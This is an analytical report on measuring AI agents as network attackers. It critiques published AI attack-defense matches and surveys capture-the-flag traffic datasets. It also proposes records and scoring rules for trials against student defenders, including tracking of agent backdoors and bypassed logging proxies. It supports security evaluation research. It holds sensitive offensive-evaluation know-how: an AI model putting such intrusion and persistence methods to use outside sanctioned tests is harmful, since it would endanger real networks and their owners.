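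The defending agent started with the administrator password to its own machine, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's address. The attacker had instructions not to guess passwords by brute force or knock services offline. The defender couldn't change passwords or block all incoming connections.

A team earned 100 points for a flag from an ordinary user's account, another 200 for a flag that required full control of the machine, and up to 200 for keeping its services available. Only one attacker got both flags. It found a command history on a public file server, took a database password from it and logged in remotely with the same password. It then used a badly configured copy of Python to take full control.

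### From 25 successful defenses to seven

Balassone and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent gained initial access, meaning it opened a command shell, logged in or ran its own code on the other team's machine. They counted a defense as successful if the agent patched at least one flaw. Under two stricter tests, an "operational defense" also required full availability, and a "complete defense" also required that the other team never got in.

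| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share | p-value, compared with initial access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Operational defense | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Complete defense | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true success rates were equal, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. All three definitions were applied to the same agent behaviour. AI was significantly better at defending by the first definition and slightly better at attacking by the other two, though the gaps in attackers' favour could easily be due to chance.

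Most of the drop came from availability. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost availability points, often because the defending agent had also changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

Other reasonable definitions of success give different rates. According to the published match results, nobody broke into 33 of the 46 machines, a 72% success rate if all that matters is keeping intruders out. Eighteen teams (39%) kept intruders out and had full availability. But 11 of those 18 hadn't patched anything, so they probably succeeded because their attacker was weak.

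Patching doesn't seem to have kept attackers out. They got into 8 of the 25 patched machines (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). Some patches probably came too late, and a flaw that is easy for the defender to find may also be easy for the attacker to find. In one match, both teams' defenders fixed the same flaw in a web page, but one did so only after the other team's attacker had used it.

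### What the numbers can support

The researchers were responding to the view that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, partly because an attacker needs only one working method. Their 2025 paper is fairly careful and doesn't claim that the findings apply to every real operation. The conference version, *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), says the same results "decisively challenge" the view that AI favors attackers. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, says the results "empirically refute" it.

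The 23 matches don't rule out a substantial advantage for AI attackers, because a gap that isn't statistically significant can still be large. For operational defense, the 95% confidence interval runs from attackers doing 14 percentage points worse than defenders to 22 points better. For complete defense, it runs from 4 points worse to 30 points better.

The significant result is also weaker than it looks. The calculation treats the 46 teams as independent, but the two teams in a match had the same machine, and the published results show that four machines were used twice (three, according to the paper's text). On three of those four, every team patched a flaw in both matches, which accounts for 12 of the 25 successful patches. Leaving out the repeat matches gives 18 patches and 13 break-ins among 38 teams, with a p-value of about 0.35.

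Balassone and colleagues argue that treating the results as independent made it harder to find a significant difference. That seems right about the link between a team's two agents, but their argument doesn't account for machines that were easy for everyone to patch.

The two tasks weren't equally difficult either. The defender could read the machine's programs and settings from the inside, and fixing any one flaw was enough. The attacker had to find a flaw from the outside and then make an exploit work. A fairer test would plant known flaws and compare how often attackers exploit each one with how often defenders repair it. The researchers also recommend using known flaws. Hack The Box gave them no list of flaws, so when an attack failed, they sometimes couldn't tell whether the agent had missed the flaw, made a mistake in the exploit, been stopped by a good defense or done nothing.

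The paper lists several other limits. The matches were short, all the machines ran Linux, and a single model played every role. Rate limits on model queries slowed the agents, which also sometimes ran out of memory for what they had read. The agents had trouble opening a remote shell with a common networking tool and didn't always follow people's suggestions for alternatives. People also had to redirect agents that had lost focus, so the matches weren't fully autonomous. The researchers couldn't add more matches because Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds in June 2025.

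Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model. In the superintelligence paper's tests, it solved 7 of the 33 jeopardy challenges in Cybench, while Claude Opus 4.5, released six months later, solved 27. A newer attacker would probably break into more than 28% of the machines if the defender stayed the same, but a newer defender would presumably be better too, and the study can't show whether attackers or defenders would improve faster.

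Two of the study's seven authors, including the first, openly list their affiliation with Alias Robotics, the company that developed CAI, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt CAI. The superintelligence paper declares no competing interests, although most of its authors work at Alias Robotics. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and the researchers, to their credit, published every match's result, so others can check their statistics.

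But the main measures depended on the researchers' judgement, because they identified break-ins and patches by reading the agents' logs. In one match they credited an attacker with initial access through a flaw in a web page. The published part of its log shows the agent reading files but failing to run commands. The rest of the log may show more, but reading files alone wouldn't clearly meet their definition of initial access. In a trial, someone with no stake in the software should make these decisions.

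### The two-to-one advantage

The follow-up, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), tests whether game theory can improve the agents' decisions. A language model turns an agent's log into an attack graph, a map of the steps from the entry point to possible targets. Software then treats the graph as a game in which the attacker chooses a route and the defender chooses which points to inspect. It calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In one example, the defender should spend about two-thirds of its effort on one point and a third on another, which limits the attacker to a 3.5% chance of success. A language model turns the result into short advice, which the system adds to the agent's instructions.

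The researchers ran attack-defense matches on two challenges, Cowsay and Pingpong, both rated "very easy". All the teams used the company's model, alias1. The table shows how four kinds of guided team did against an unguided team. The remaining matches were draws.

| Agents with guidance | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
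| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
| Both, sharing one graph | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

The claimed advantage of "roughly 2:1" comes from the last row's Pingpong result, which is closer to 1.8 to 1. On Cowsay, the same kind of team won only slightly more often than it lost, and guiding only the defender worked much better.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they ran 25 matches for each pairing, but a win rate of 52.4% isn't possible with 25 matches, since each would count for 4 percentage points. It fits 21 matches, with 11 wins, 6 losses and 4 draws. If the two teams were equally good, the guided team would still win at least 11 of the 17 decisive matches about 17% of the time. The researchers also tried several kinds of team on two challenges, which makes it more likely that at least one would get a result like this by chance.

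There is better evidence that the attacker and defender on a team benefit from sharing information. Teams that shared one graph beat teams with separate graphs by 55% to 15% on Cowsay and 42.9% to 14.3% on Pingpong. But both kinds of team had game-theoretic guidance, so this doesn't show that the guidance helped. Testing that would have required a team that shared information without the guidance, and none of the teams described did.

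The guided attackers' poor results may matter more for a trial with people. The researchers suspect that the advice carried so much weight in these agents' instructions that they fixated on routes that no longer worked. If so, an agent could have the same problem whenever students repair something after it has made its plan. The guidance did seem to help in a separate test on a machine with no opponent, where success rose from 2 of 15 attempts to 6 of 14. The sample is small, but a plan would plausibly be more useful when nobody is changing the network.

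### A rehearsal without people

The design is attractive for a trial mainly because it is cheap to repeat. The 23 matches took less than six hours and about $194 in model fees, just over $8 per match, although the costs for three teams are missing. With 46 attempts, the margin of error on the 28% break-in rate is about 13 percentage points. Four hundred attempts would reduce it to between 4 and 5 points and cost about $1,700 at the same price. A newer model attacking a whole office network for two days would cost far more, but it would still be easier to arrange than another national final. The repeated matches would need to use many different machines, or a few easy ones could again dominate the result.

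Hack The Box's software counted flags and checked availability automatically, so nobody had to judge a written report. However, attackers gained access in 13 cases and captured a user flag in only six, so a count of flags alone would have missed more than half the break-ins. Organisers could improve on this by putting one flag where any successful intruder can read it immediately and others deeper in the machine.

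Organisers could also use agent-only matches to find faults before they book human defenders. In nine of the 23 matches, neither side captured a flag and both kept all 200 availability points. If this happened in rehearsal, organisers would know that the machines were too hard for the agents or the time too short. A few extra minutes might not be enough, since 20-minute matches between different models on ten machines in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) still ended in ties 40–50% of the time.

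The scoring would also have needed attention, because availability decided 10 of the 11 matches that had a winner. The two sides had equal flag points in those 10. On one machine, the teams finished with 0 and 40 points although neither had broken in or patched anything. The defending agents may have damaged their own services, or the machine may have been faulty from the start. Running the machine for 15 minutes without agents would have shown which.

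Using the same agent on both sides also tests whether the set-up is fair. Team 2 won 9 of the 11 decisive matches despite having the same model and software as Team 1. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so it may just be luck. But the researchers didn't randomise or alternate the order in which they set up the agents, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the results. Organisers could swap the two sides' equipment halfway through a rehearsal to see whether the advantage moves with it.

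They should rehearse on a network that resembles the final one but has different flaws. Otherwise the agent's developers might tune it to the machines the students will defend.

A rehearsal like this can't show how well people would detect the agent. In these matches, "detection" meant that a defending agent had found a flaw in its own machine, not that it had noticed an intruder. The researchers also didn't measure how long intruders went unnoticed by the AI defenders or whether those defenders could remove them.

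The conditions also gave the attackers no reason to hide. Their instructions were to use the quickest methods, and every defender knew an attack was coming within 15 minutes. A student might need all 15 minutes to find out what the machine does. An AI defender can read a log much faster than a student, but it may ignore a login that a person would find odd. Success against AI defenders therefore can't be converted into a success rate against people, and it isn't clear whether such an estimate would be too high or too low.

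## Packet captures and logs released from competitions

Matches between agents can't show how people would respond to an AI attacker, but competition organisers have been recording people under attack for many years. Several have released packet captures of the network traffic, and a few have also released logs. Most of these recordings don't show when an attacker got in, when anybody noticed or when the attacker lost access, which makes it hard to work out how quickly students notice a human attacker and compare that with how quickly they notice an AI one.

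NCCDC's rules let officials log and release anything that happens on the competition network, and officials take no responsibility for passwords or other information that competitors put there. But the injects, scoring sheets and teams' own reports have to stay in the competition area, so the public may get the traffic without the incident reports that would help explain it.

### What researchers can still get

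The best-documented collegiate release comes from the national finals. The LANDER project's *NCCDC logs-20170413* (2017) describes 1.08 TB of traffic from ten student teams over two days. The University of Southern California hosts the data, and researchers have to apply for access and accept a use agreement. The listing permits commercial use but not archiving. The project also lists captures from the finals of 2011, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2016.

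The 2017 description includes the address plan, so a researcher can tell which team owned a machine and often which service it ran. It doesn't identify which connections were attacks.

Less is certain about the regional captures. *Public Datasets (PCAPs)*, part of the manual for the intrusion detection program Suricata, and *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* both list the Mid-Atlantic traffic. A list for Malcolm, a traffic analysis tool, names a public archive for the Western regional. These entries don't give years, sizes or terms of use, and the files may no longer be available to download.

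DEF CON captures go back further. In a message to the Dailydave mailing list, kowsik (2009) announced a searchable copy of that year's traffic, totalling 25 million packets. *dc ctf 2019 finals*, released by a later organiser, Order of the Overflow, includes a record of every exploitation the game software logged. For 2020, the group added the teams' support tickets and its messages with their captains. But somebody downloaded the files so heavily that the group called its storage bills "unreal". It now sends visitors to DEF CON's own server, without confirming that the data is there.

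| Data | Year | Size | Labels for attacks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National collegiate finals | 2011–2013, 2015–2017 | 1.08 TB for 2017 | None described for 2017 | 2017 on request, listed until 2030 |
| Mid-Atlantic and Western regionals | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Publicly listed, downloads unconfirmed |
| DEF CON final | 2009 | 7 GB | None described | Public in 2009, now unconfirmed |
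| DEF CON finals | 2018–2021 | 1.7 GB database for 2019, plus packets | Game records from 2019 on | Moved to DEF CON's server |
| Cyber Grand Challenge final | 2016 | Unclear | Round-by-round results | Unconfirmed |
| US military academies' exercise | 2009 | 15.3 GB | Coarse | Download link lost |

The military data seems to have disappeared when West Point's website moved. fkie-cad's *CDX CTF 2009*, an entry in a catalogue of security datasets, includes a request for readers to get in touch if they find a working link. Organisers of a trial should leave a copy of their data with an archive that will outlast their website.

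### Who sent the attack?

In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) tested whether software could identify a hacking team from its attacks. They used traffic from the 2013 DEF CON final, which had 20 teams. They reassembled the packets into streams of data. For each stream, they recorded the time, service, sender, target and a fingerprint of the contents, and counted how often each byte and processor instruction appeared.

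*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016), a follow-up, describes how the researchers prepared the data. They converted the files to another format and ran the slow reassembly step on many of them at once. This produced about 10 million "attacks", although the researchers seem to have counted streams without checking whether each one stole a flag.

For each target team, the researchers trained the software on the earliest 90% of attacks, then tested whether it could identify the sender of each attack in the remaining 10%. Random guessing among the 19 possible attackers would be right about 5% of the time. The best of the four methods, a random forest, was right 37% of the time. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts attacks with a series of simple tests.

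Copied exploits caused most of the errors. Nunes and colleagues called an attack deceptive if several teams had used the same payload (attack data) against the same target. Just under 35% of distinct attacks were deceptive by this definition, but teams repeated them so often that copies sent by teams after the first made up almost 90% of all attacks. Most of the copying teams probably wanted flags and weren't trying to disguise themselves, so "deceptive" describes the effect of the copying better than the teams' motive.

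The researchers then removed some of the copies from the training data. Their best version kept only copies from the three teams that had used each payload most often, and they report that it raised average accuracy to 42%. However, their figures for the 20 individual targets average only 38%, barely better than before. Accuracy improved for 11 targets and fell for nine, in one case from 48% to 16%. The researchers also chose three teams after trying other numbers, apparently on the same test data, which would tend to make the method look better than it is.

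The software's answers could be checked only because the network addresses identified the teams. A trial needs a similar record, hidden from the defenders, of which attacker used which address and when. If an AI agent and a professional both used the same public exploit against the same students, the packet contents might not show whose attack worked.

### What the badges and observers recorded

Packets also can't show how the defenders worked together. The US Army Research Laboratory and its partners studied teamwork at two Mid-Atlantic regionals. At the first, students wore badges with infrared sensors that recorded when they were face to face. *Cybersecurity teams that don't interact much perform best* (2018) reports that teams with less face-to-face contact usually did better. Norbou Buchler, who led the research, explained that successful teams "already know what to do".

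Doing badly may also make a team talk more, since students have to discuss problems such as a failed mail server. The infrared sensors recorded contact between students but not what they discussed, and would have missed typed messages. The result is therefore not a reason to discourage students from talking.

*Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018) covers the eight teams at the following year's regional. An observer sat with each team and rated its teamwork on a 13-point form, and students answered a survey about their skills and experience. The researchers compared the ratings and survey answers with the competition scores using Bayesian regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with success and how uncertain that estimate is. Effective collaboration, experience and specialised roles were all associated with better results.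 This is compatible with the badge study, since a team can collaborate well without many conversations.

Eight teams are very few for separating three factors, especially since experienced teams probably also have clearer roles. The observers may also have known who was winning, because a large screen near the teams showed their service scores throughout the event. An observer might rate a team's collaboration more generously after seeing that its services were up. In a trial, people who haven't seen the scores could rate recordings of the teams.

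Both studies aim to explain scores over a whole competition, so they can't show when a particular student noticed a particular intruder. *Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work*, a proof-of-concept study at the Pacific Rim regional, came closer by collecting data on situational awareness, or how well defenders understand what is happening around them.

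### Reconstructing a break-in from packets

For the 2017 national capture, the organisers recorded traffic at the core switch, which connected the student teams to the red team and the officials. A researcher reconstructing a break-in would find the attack from outside in the capture. But if the attacker then moved from a team's web server to another machine on the same part of the network, the capture might not include that traffic.

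Jones and Conrad (2012), in *"Capture the Flag" Data Capture Experiences*, also warn that a large capture can leave out the traffic a researcher wants to study. They worked for CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, and recorded about 16 GB at the 2012 Mid-Atlantic event. They had also recorded 544 GB over two years at a security conference, but missed most of the traffic from its hacking contest because the contest ran in the cloud.

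Encryption also hides some of the activity. In 2017 each team had to keep four remote-login services running over SSH, which encrypts the whole session. The packets show when a session began and how much data it carried, but not what anyone typed, so an attacker with a stolen password could look very much like a student doing repairs. Server logs might distinguish them, but the release contains only packets.

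The attacks are also mixed with service checks, generated traffic, activity from volunteers acting as users, and the students' own browsing. The description lists some of the addresses used for scoring, so a researcher could remove part of this other traffic but would still have to find the attacks in the rest.

Sangster, O'Connor and colleagues, in *Toward Instrumenting Network Warfare Competitions to Generate Labeled Datasets*, tried to solve this problem while recording the traffic. In the 2009 military exercise, about 30 attackers from the US National Security Agency (NSA) faced teams from eight military colleges for four days. The researchers put one sensor on the attackers' connection and one on each side of West Point's network boundary. Traffic at the first sensor came mainly from the attackers, and comparing traffic at the other two showed what West Point's filters had blocked.

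But the attackers sent harmless web and email traffic to hide their attacks, so the first sensor could provide only rough labels. Sangster and colleagues concluded that precise labels would require a log of the attackers' commands, and recommended adding host logs and snapshots of the machines. West Point also suffered no major compromise, so even perfect labels would have shown little about how its students find and remove an intruder.

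Different records can be combined only if their clocks agree. The log samples in fkie-cad's entry carry dates in November 2011, more than two years after the exercise. Either the clocks were wrong or the logs came from another event. One log line contains two timestamps 51 seconds apart, long enough for an agent to run dozens of commands.

None of these records shows what the defenders thought. DEF CON's support tickets and captains' messages come closest, but they contain only what teams chose to tell the organisers. If a team saw an odd connection and decided to ignore it, that decision would not appear in them.

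### Training a detector on a competition

Competition captures can also mislead people who build intrusion detectors. Sangster and colleagues report that in the simulated attacks DARPA released in 1998 and 1999, every malicious packet had a time-to-live value of 126 or 253. Time-to-live is a counter that each router reduces by one, so it has nothing to do with whether a packet is harmful. A detector could get excellent results on this data by checking that number and then fail on any other network.

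A detector trained on data from an AI trial could make the same kind of mistake by learning the address of the agent's computer or the timing of its requests. Researchers should test the detector on data from a different event, with the agent running on different equipment.

Another problem is that attacks make up too much of the traffic in competitions, about half of it by Sangster and colleagues' estimate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious connections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 competition connections, it would raise 4,950 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be correct. In a company where 100 connections in a million are malicious, it would raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones for every million connections, so only about 1% of its alerts would be correct.

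Researchers who only need traffic to train a detector have many other datasets to choose from. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reviews 89 public ones. Competition recordings are worth the extra trouble mainly because they capture people attacking and defending.

### What an AI trial should record

A trial would need at least six records, all using the same clock.

| Record | What to keep | What it adds |
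|---|---|---|
| Packets | Traffic at the core switch and inside each team's network | When machines communicated and how much data left |
| Host logs | Logins, programs started and file changes, plus regular snapshots | What happened on each machine |
| Service checks | The time and result of every check | When services failed and recovered |
| Defender tickets | One line for each suspicion and response, including false alarms | What the students noticed and decided |
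| Agent transcript | Everything the model read and wrote, including refusals and memory summaries | What the agent appeared to be trying to do |
| Tool calls | Each command, its output, and its start and finish times | What the agent did |

The host logs should go immediately to a computer that neither the agent nor the students can reach. Attackers delete logs, and students can destroy them by accident when they restore a machine. The receiving computer should add its own timestamp, because anyone who controls a server can change its clock.

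Officials should record tool calls on the agent's own computer as well as at any proxy, since attackers bypassed the proxy at the 2026 Western regional. They would also need an equivalent log of human attackers' commands, or researchers would know much more about the agent's break-ins than about the humans'.

Tickets are the most awkward record to collect. Writing them takes time away from defending, and a student who has to note every suspicion may become more suspicious. Screen recordings would interrupt students less but take far longer to review. Sangster and colleagues warn that some competitors may refuse any recording on their own workstations. The best compromise is probably to collect one-line tickets from everyone and screen recordings from students who agree to them.

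An invented example shows how the records fit together.

| Time | Record | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | Tool call, host log | The agent logs in to the webmail server with a default password |
| 10:58:30 | Tool call | The agent adds its own SSH key, so that it can return without a password |
| 11:20:15 | Packets | The server sends 40 MB to the agent's computer |
| 11:34:20 | Ticket | A student writes, "Strange login on webmail, checking" |
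| 11:41:05 | Host log | The student changes the password and ends the agent's session |
| 11:41:40 | Tool call, host log | The agent returns with its key |
| 11:45:00 | Service check | Webmail fails |
| 11:52:00 | Ticket | A student writes, "Webmail still had the old password, fixed" |
| 12:06:10 | Host log | A student deletes the key and ends the new session |
| 12:07–16:00 | Tool calls | The agent tries repeatedly to return and fails |
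| 14:00:00 | Incident report | The team submits its account of the intrusion |

The agent got in at 10:42:07 and the students detected it at 11:34:20, about 52 minutes later. Their first attempt to evict it lasted 35 seconds. They finally removed it at 12:06:10, 84 minutes after it got in.

A researcher with only the packets would see several encrypted sessions and might mistake the agent's return for a student logging in to make repairs. With only the incident report's submission time, the researcher would date the detection almost two and a half hours late. With only the service check, the researcher might conclude that the agent had broken webmail, but the students' ticket shows that they caused the failure by changing the password.

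The time of eviction is certain only because the agent kept trying to return. If it had moved on to another target, its inactivity wouldn't prove it had lost access. Researchers should therefore keep a snapshot of each machine and test all the agent's backdoors on a copy after the event. A backdoor that still works means the students never fully removed the agent, even if the agent didn't use it again.

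### Passwords and personal data

Nobody anonymised the 2017 national capture, which includes the students' internet traffic. The services students had to keep running included FTP file transfers and POP3 email, which send passwords unencrypted unless administrators add protection. Exposing the passwords of invented employees does no harm, but a student who reused a real password on a competition machine may have given it to everyone who later obtained the files.

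Records from a trial with AI would also contain account keys. An attacker at the 2026 Western regional found the keys to student teams' Claude accounts, and an agent that did the same would copy them into its transcript. Officials should search all the records for keys and cancel every key they find before releasing anything.

They could anonymise the data, but Jones and Conrad object that anonymised captures lose critical information and that researchers can't match them with other records. Giving each name and address its own substitute and using it throughout the data would avoid some of this loss. It would be simpler to give students invented accounts from the start and keep their personal ones off the competition network, which would leave less to remove.

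NCCDC's rule allows organisers to release network traffic, but a student who accepted it might still be surprised to find their chat messages and screen recordings online. Researchers should ask for separate consent to publish these, and students who refuse should still be able to compete.

### Released data and later models

Old captures can already help an attacker, as they helped Swarnam before the 2026 regionals. Like the public team packets, they could also end up in a later model's training data even if nobody deliberately gives it the files.

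The agent's transcripts are probably a greater risk than the packets. Language models learn mostly from text, and a transcript of a successful attack records in plain text what the agent tried and whether it worked. Training on many such transcripts could make a model better at attacking networks in general, so building a new network for the next trial would solve only part of the problem.

Organisers could add a canary string, a unique piece of random text, to every file so that AI developers can find the files and exclude them from training. This helps only if developers search for the string and people who copy the data leave it in. Organisers could also require researchers to apply for access, as the LANDER project does for the 2017 final. They would then have a list of who has the files and could prohibit training in the agreement, but it would be harder for outsiders to check the results.

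A reasonable compromise would be to publish every team's entry, detection and eviction times immediately and share the full transcripts only on request. The times would let anyone redo most of the statistics but would teach a model very little about how to break in. Organisers could also withhold all records from a few networks, so that they could test later models on networks those models were unlikely to have seen.

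## Which scoring rules suit a trial of an AI attacker

Even with complete logs, researchers have to decide what to count. Competition points usually reflect both the attacker's work and the defenders', so the table compares the main scoring rules and suggests what to do with each in a trial.

| Rule | What it measures | Whose performance it reflects | How people can game it | In a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
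| Service checks | Whether a required service works | Attackers, defenders and the organisers' equipment | Run a fake service, or answer only the scoring software | Keep, but record who caused each failure |
| Flags | Whether an attacker read or changed particular data | Mostly the attacker's | Steal from the same flaw every tick, or copy a rival's exploit | Keep, but count each objective once per network |
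| Injects | How well defenders do business tasks on time | The defenders' | Submit a template or a chatbot's text | Keep as workload, but leave out of the attacker's results |
| Red team deductions | Break-ins that attackers reported and officials accepted | Attackers, report writers and officials | Repeat whatever costs the defenders most points | Drop from the attacker's results |
| Incident-report credit | How well defenders explain an intrusion | Defenders and markers | Write well about very little, or stay silent when unsure | Change to a check of the facts |
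| Product formulas | Several results multiplied together | Everybody's | Leave flaws unpatched to protect availability | Drop |

Capturing flags is the most useful scoring rule to keep, because software can confirm that an agent reached an objective without anyone judging a report. But an agent that knows what a flag looks like can search every disk for it, and finding it that way is little evidence that the agent could find anything valuable. Organisers could instead disguise the flag as ordinary data, such as one invented customer among 5,000, with a different name in each network. The agent would have to submit the whole customer table, and software could check it for the invented name.

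Service checks provide less information about the attacker, but a trial needs them to stop defenders from winning by switching everything off. The checks should record more than a pass or a fail. The software in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* distinguishes services that are working, degraded or unreachable, and those that work but have missing or altered flags. It also has a separate code for errors in the checker, so that organisers don't blame a team for them.

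CAIBench then adds the results into one total, which hides much of this detail. A team earns 13 points for each one-minute round in which a service passes every check. Keeping one service working for a full 20-minute match would earn 260 points, more than the 200 for capturing a flag that requires full control of a rival's machine.

Incident reports are worth keeping because they show what the defenders understood. Under NCCDC's rules, an incomplete report earns no points. That is reasonable in a student competition, but it would waste information in a trial, since students who identify two of the three machines an agent entered have found most of the intrusion. Markers could compare each report with the agent's log and record whether the defenders correctly identified how the agent got in, when, which machines it reached, what it took and how it could return. They wouldn't grade writing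 style, and a good report wouldn't reduce the attacker's result.

Formulas that multiply their terms are the least suitable. Price and colleagues multiplied the terms of the Cyber Grand Challenge score so that no machine could win by excelling at only one thing, but multiplication can also reward a team for taking down its own services. According to *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution*, a team's score in the 2013 DEF CON final was the value of the flags it captured minus the value of those it lost, multiplied by its availability. Taken literally, this means that a team that lost 100 points more than it captured would score −100 with perfect availability, −50 if its services worked half the time, and 0 if it switched them off.

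A badly chosen scoring term also causes problems. In the Cyber Grand Challenge qualifier, a program counted as vulnerable if an attacker could crash it. Team Shellphish found that at least one rival had replaced crashing instructions with a command to exit. The program still stopped running, but this didn't count as a crash, so the rival got points for defense.

### What to record about the attacker

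A trial should report the attacker's results separately from any team's total, in units that mean something outside the competition.

| Measure | Definition | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first access | From the start of the attack until the agent first logs in to a defended machine or runs a command on it | Agent's commands and host logs |
| Hours of access held | Total time during which the agent has at least one working way into the network | Host logs and tests of its backdoors |
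| Objectives reached | Number of different planted flags the agent submits | Flag server |
| Time to detection | From first access until a defender records a suspicion about that intrusion | Defenders' tickets |
| Time to eviction | From first access until the agent's last way in stops working | Host logs and tests of its backdoors |
| Disruption caused | Hours of service lost because of the attacker | Service checks and change logs |
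| Cost of the run | Spending on the model, tools and people | Bills and timesheets |

An agent's average time to first access can be misleading if it leaves out failed attacks. Suppose an agent gets into six of ten networks, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 9 hours, and never gets into the other four. Its average is 3.7 hours. An agent that breaks into one network in ten minutes and fails against the other nine would look far better, with an average of ten minutes. Researchers should instead report the share of networks the agent had entered by each hour, which would be 50% after five hours for the first agent and never more than 10% for the second. They should report detection times the same way, because leaving out unnoticed intrusions would make the defenders look quicker than they were.

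A measure of hours of access also needs to specify whether it counts machine-hours or time inside the company. An agent with backdoors on five machines for two hours has ten machine-hours of access but has been inside the company for only two hours. The number of machines is worth reporting separately because it affects how hard the agent is to remove.

*Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (2017) gives sample rules for an exercise in which the red team earns points for its presence on a company's network. Defenders who claim to have removed an intruder must show officials log entries proving that it can't reconnect. This is stricter than accepting the defenders' word, but they can only provide logs for the routes they know about. The backdoor tests after the event would find the others.

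A trial could combine stealth and success in one score. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes a contest on industrial control systems that used a detection modifier of 2 − x/6, where x is the number of detection mechanisms an attack triggered. The modifier fell from 2 for an attack that triggered none to 1 for an attack that triggered six.

If a trial multiplied the number of objectives reached by this modifier, the choice of divisor could decide which agent looked more dangerous. With the organisers' divisor of 6, a quiet agent that reached three objectives without triggering any mechanisms would score 6, while a noisy one that reached five and triggered six mechanisms would score 5. Dividing by 12 instead would put the noisy agent ahead, 7.5 to 6. A triggered alarm also doesn't mean that a person noticed it, so a trial with human defenders should measure detection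 by the tickets those defenders file.

The industrial contest's rule on repeated attacks is worth copying. If a team achieved the same goal several times, only its best attack counted. This prevents an attacker from building up a large score with one method, and a trial could still log the repeated attacks.

### Who took the service down?

Disruption is the hardest measure to get right, because defenders break services too, as the AI agents often did in their 23 matches.

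A hypothetical network has ten services, each checked every five minutes for 16 hours, which makes 192 checks per service and 1,920 in total. Of these, 240 fail. Officials trace 150 failures to an AI attacker and 90 to the defenders' own changes, such as a bad firewall rule. If each failure represents five minutes of downtime, the services were down for a combined 20 hours, and the attacker caused 12.5 of those hours.

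If researchers attributed all 240 failures to the agent, they would conclude that it disrupted 12.5% of the service time, when it disrupted 7.8%. The mistake is worse if they compare the agent with a human professional who attacked a similar team.

| | AI agent | Human professional |
|---|---|---|
| Failures traced to the attacker | 150 | 180 |
| Failures traced to the defenders' own changes | 90 | 20 |
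| All failures | 240 | 200 |
| Service-hours lost to the attacker | 12.5 | 15 |

When all failures are counted, the agent looks 20% more disruptive than the professional. But the agent's opponents happened to cause more failures themselves, and when only the failures caused by the attacker are counted, the professional was 20% more disruptive than the agent.

However, defenders often make bad changes because they are under attack. Suppose that hasty attempts to remove the attacker caused 60 of the 90 failures in the agent's network and 10 of the 20 in the professional's. Adding these to the failures that the attackers caused directly gives 210 for the agent and 190 for the professional, so the agent is ahead again. The direct counts are better evidence of what each attacker could break, while the combined counts are closer to the harm its presence would do to a company. Researchers should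 report direct failures, failures caused by the defenders' response, and unrelated failures separately, and decide before the trial which comparison matters most.

Some causes of service problems will be hard to separate. At the 2026 national final, Qweary filled the disk of one service and believes this kept it down for most of the second day. The disk filled quickly because the students were recording every packet, so both sides contributed. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, one machine's exploits left an endless loop running after they had scored. The loop could slow other services on the same computer, and Price and colleagues say this made the culprit hard to identify. Officials will therefore need categories for shared and unknown causes.

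They should also attribute whole outages instead of individual failed checks. If the domain-name service fails, all ten services might become unreachable at once. The agent's 150 failed checks could be a single 75-minute outage across the whole network, or one service that was down for 12.5 hours. Reporting the number and length of outages would show the difference.

The existing rules only partly help with attribution. The war game's sample rules award the red team five points for stopping a critical service, but officials confirm the stoppage by testing whether the service has been down for ten minutes, which can't show who stopped it. A trial could extend NECCDL's rule for failed employee logins by asking students to explain the root cause of every outage. Students would have a reason to blame the attacker, so officials should check each explanation against the logs, preferably without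 knowing whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

An outage also matters more at some times than others. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, describe a score from the 2010 iCTF contest that allowed for this. An attacker gained points for attacking a service while it was in use and lost points for attacking it at other times. The organisers divided the total by the highest possible total. An attacker that hit a service for four of the six hours it was in use, and for one hour when it wasn't, would score (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5. For a trial, it would be simpler to mark the important hours in advance, such as those of a sale at the online shop, and report disruption in those hours separately.

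### What the attack cost

Many more people could afford to repeat an attack that costs $500 in model fees than one that costs $500,000.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) offers a good way to measure how success depends on spending. The researchers ran language models on the Cybench challenges with a spending limit for each attempt, and used the records to work out how many challenges each model would have solved with less money. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% within $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% within $2.10. Spending more than $0.80 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because GPT-5.5 solved most of its challenges cheaply. Comparing the same models at a different budget could therefore give a different result.

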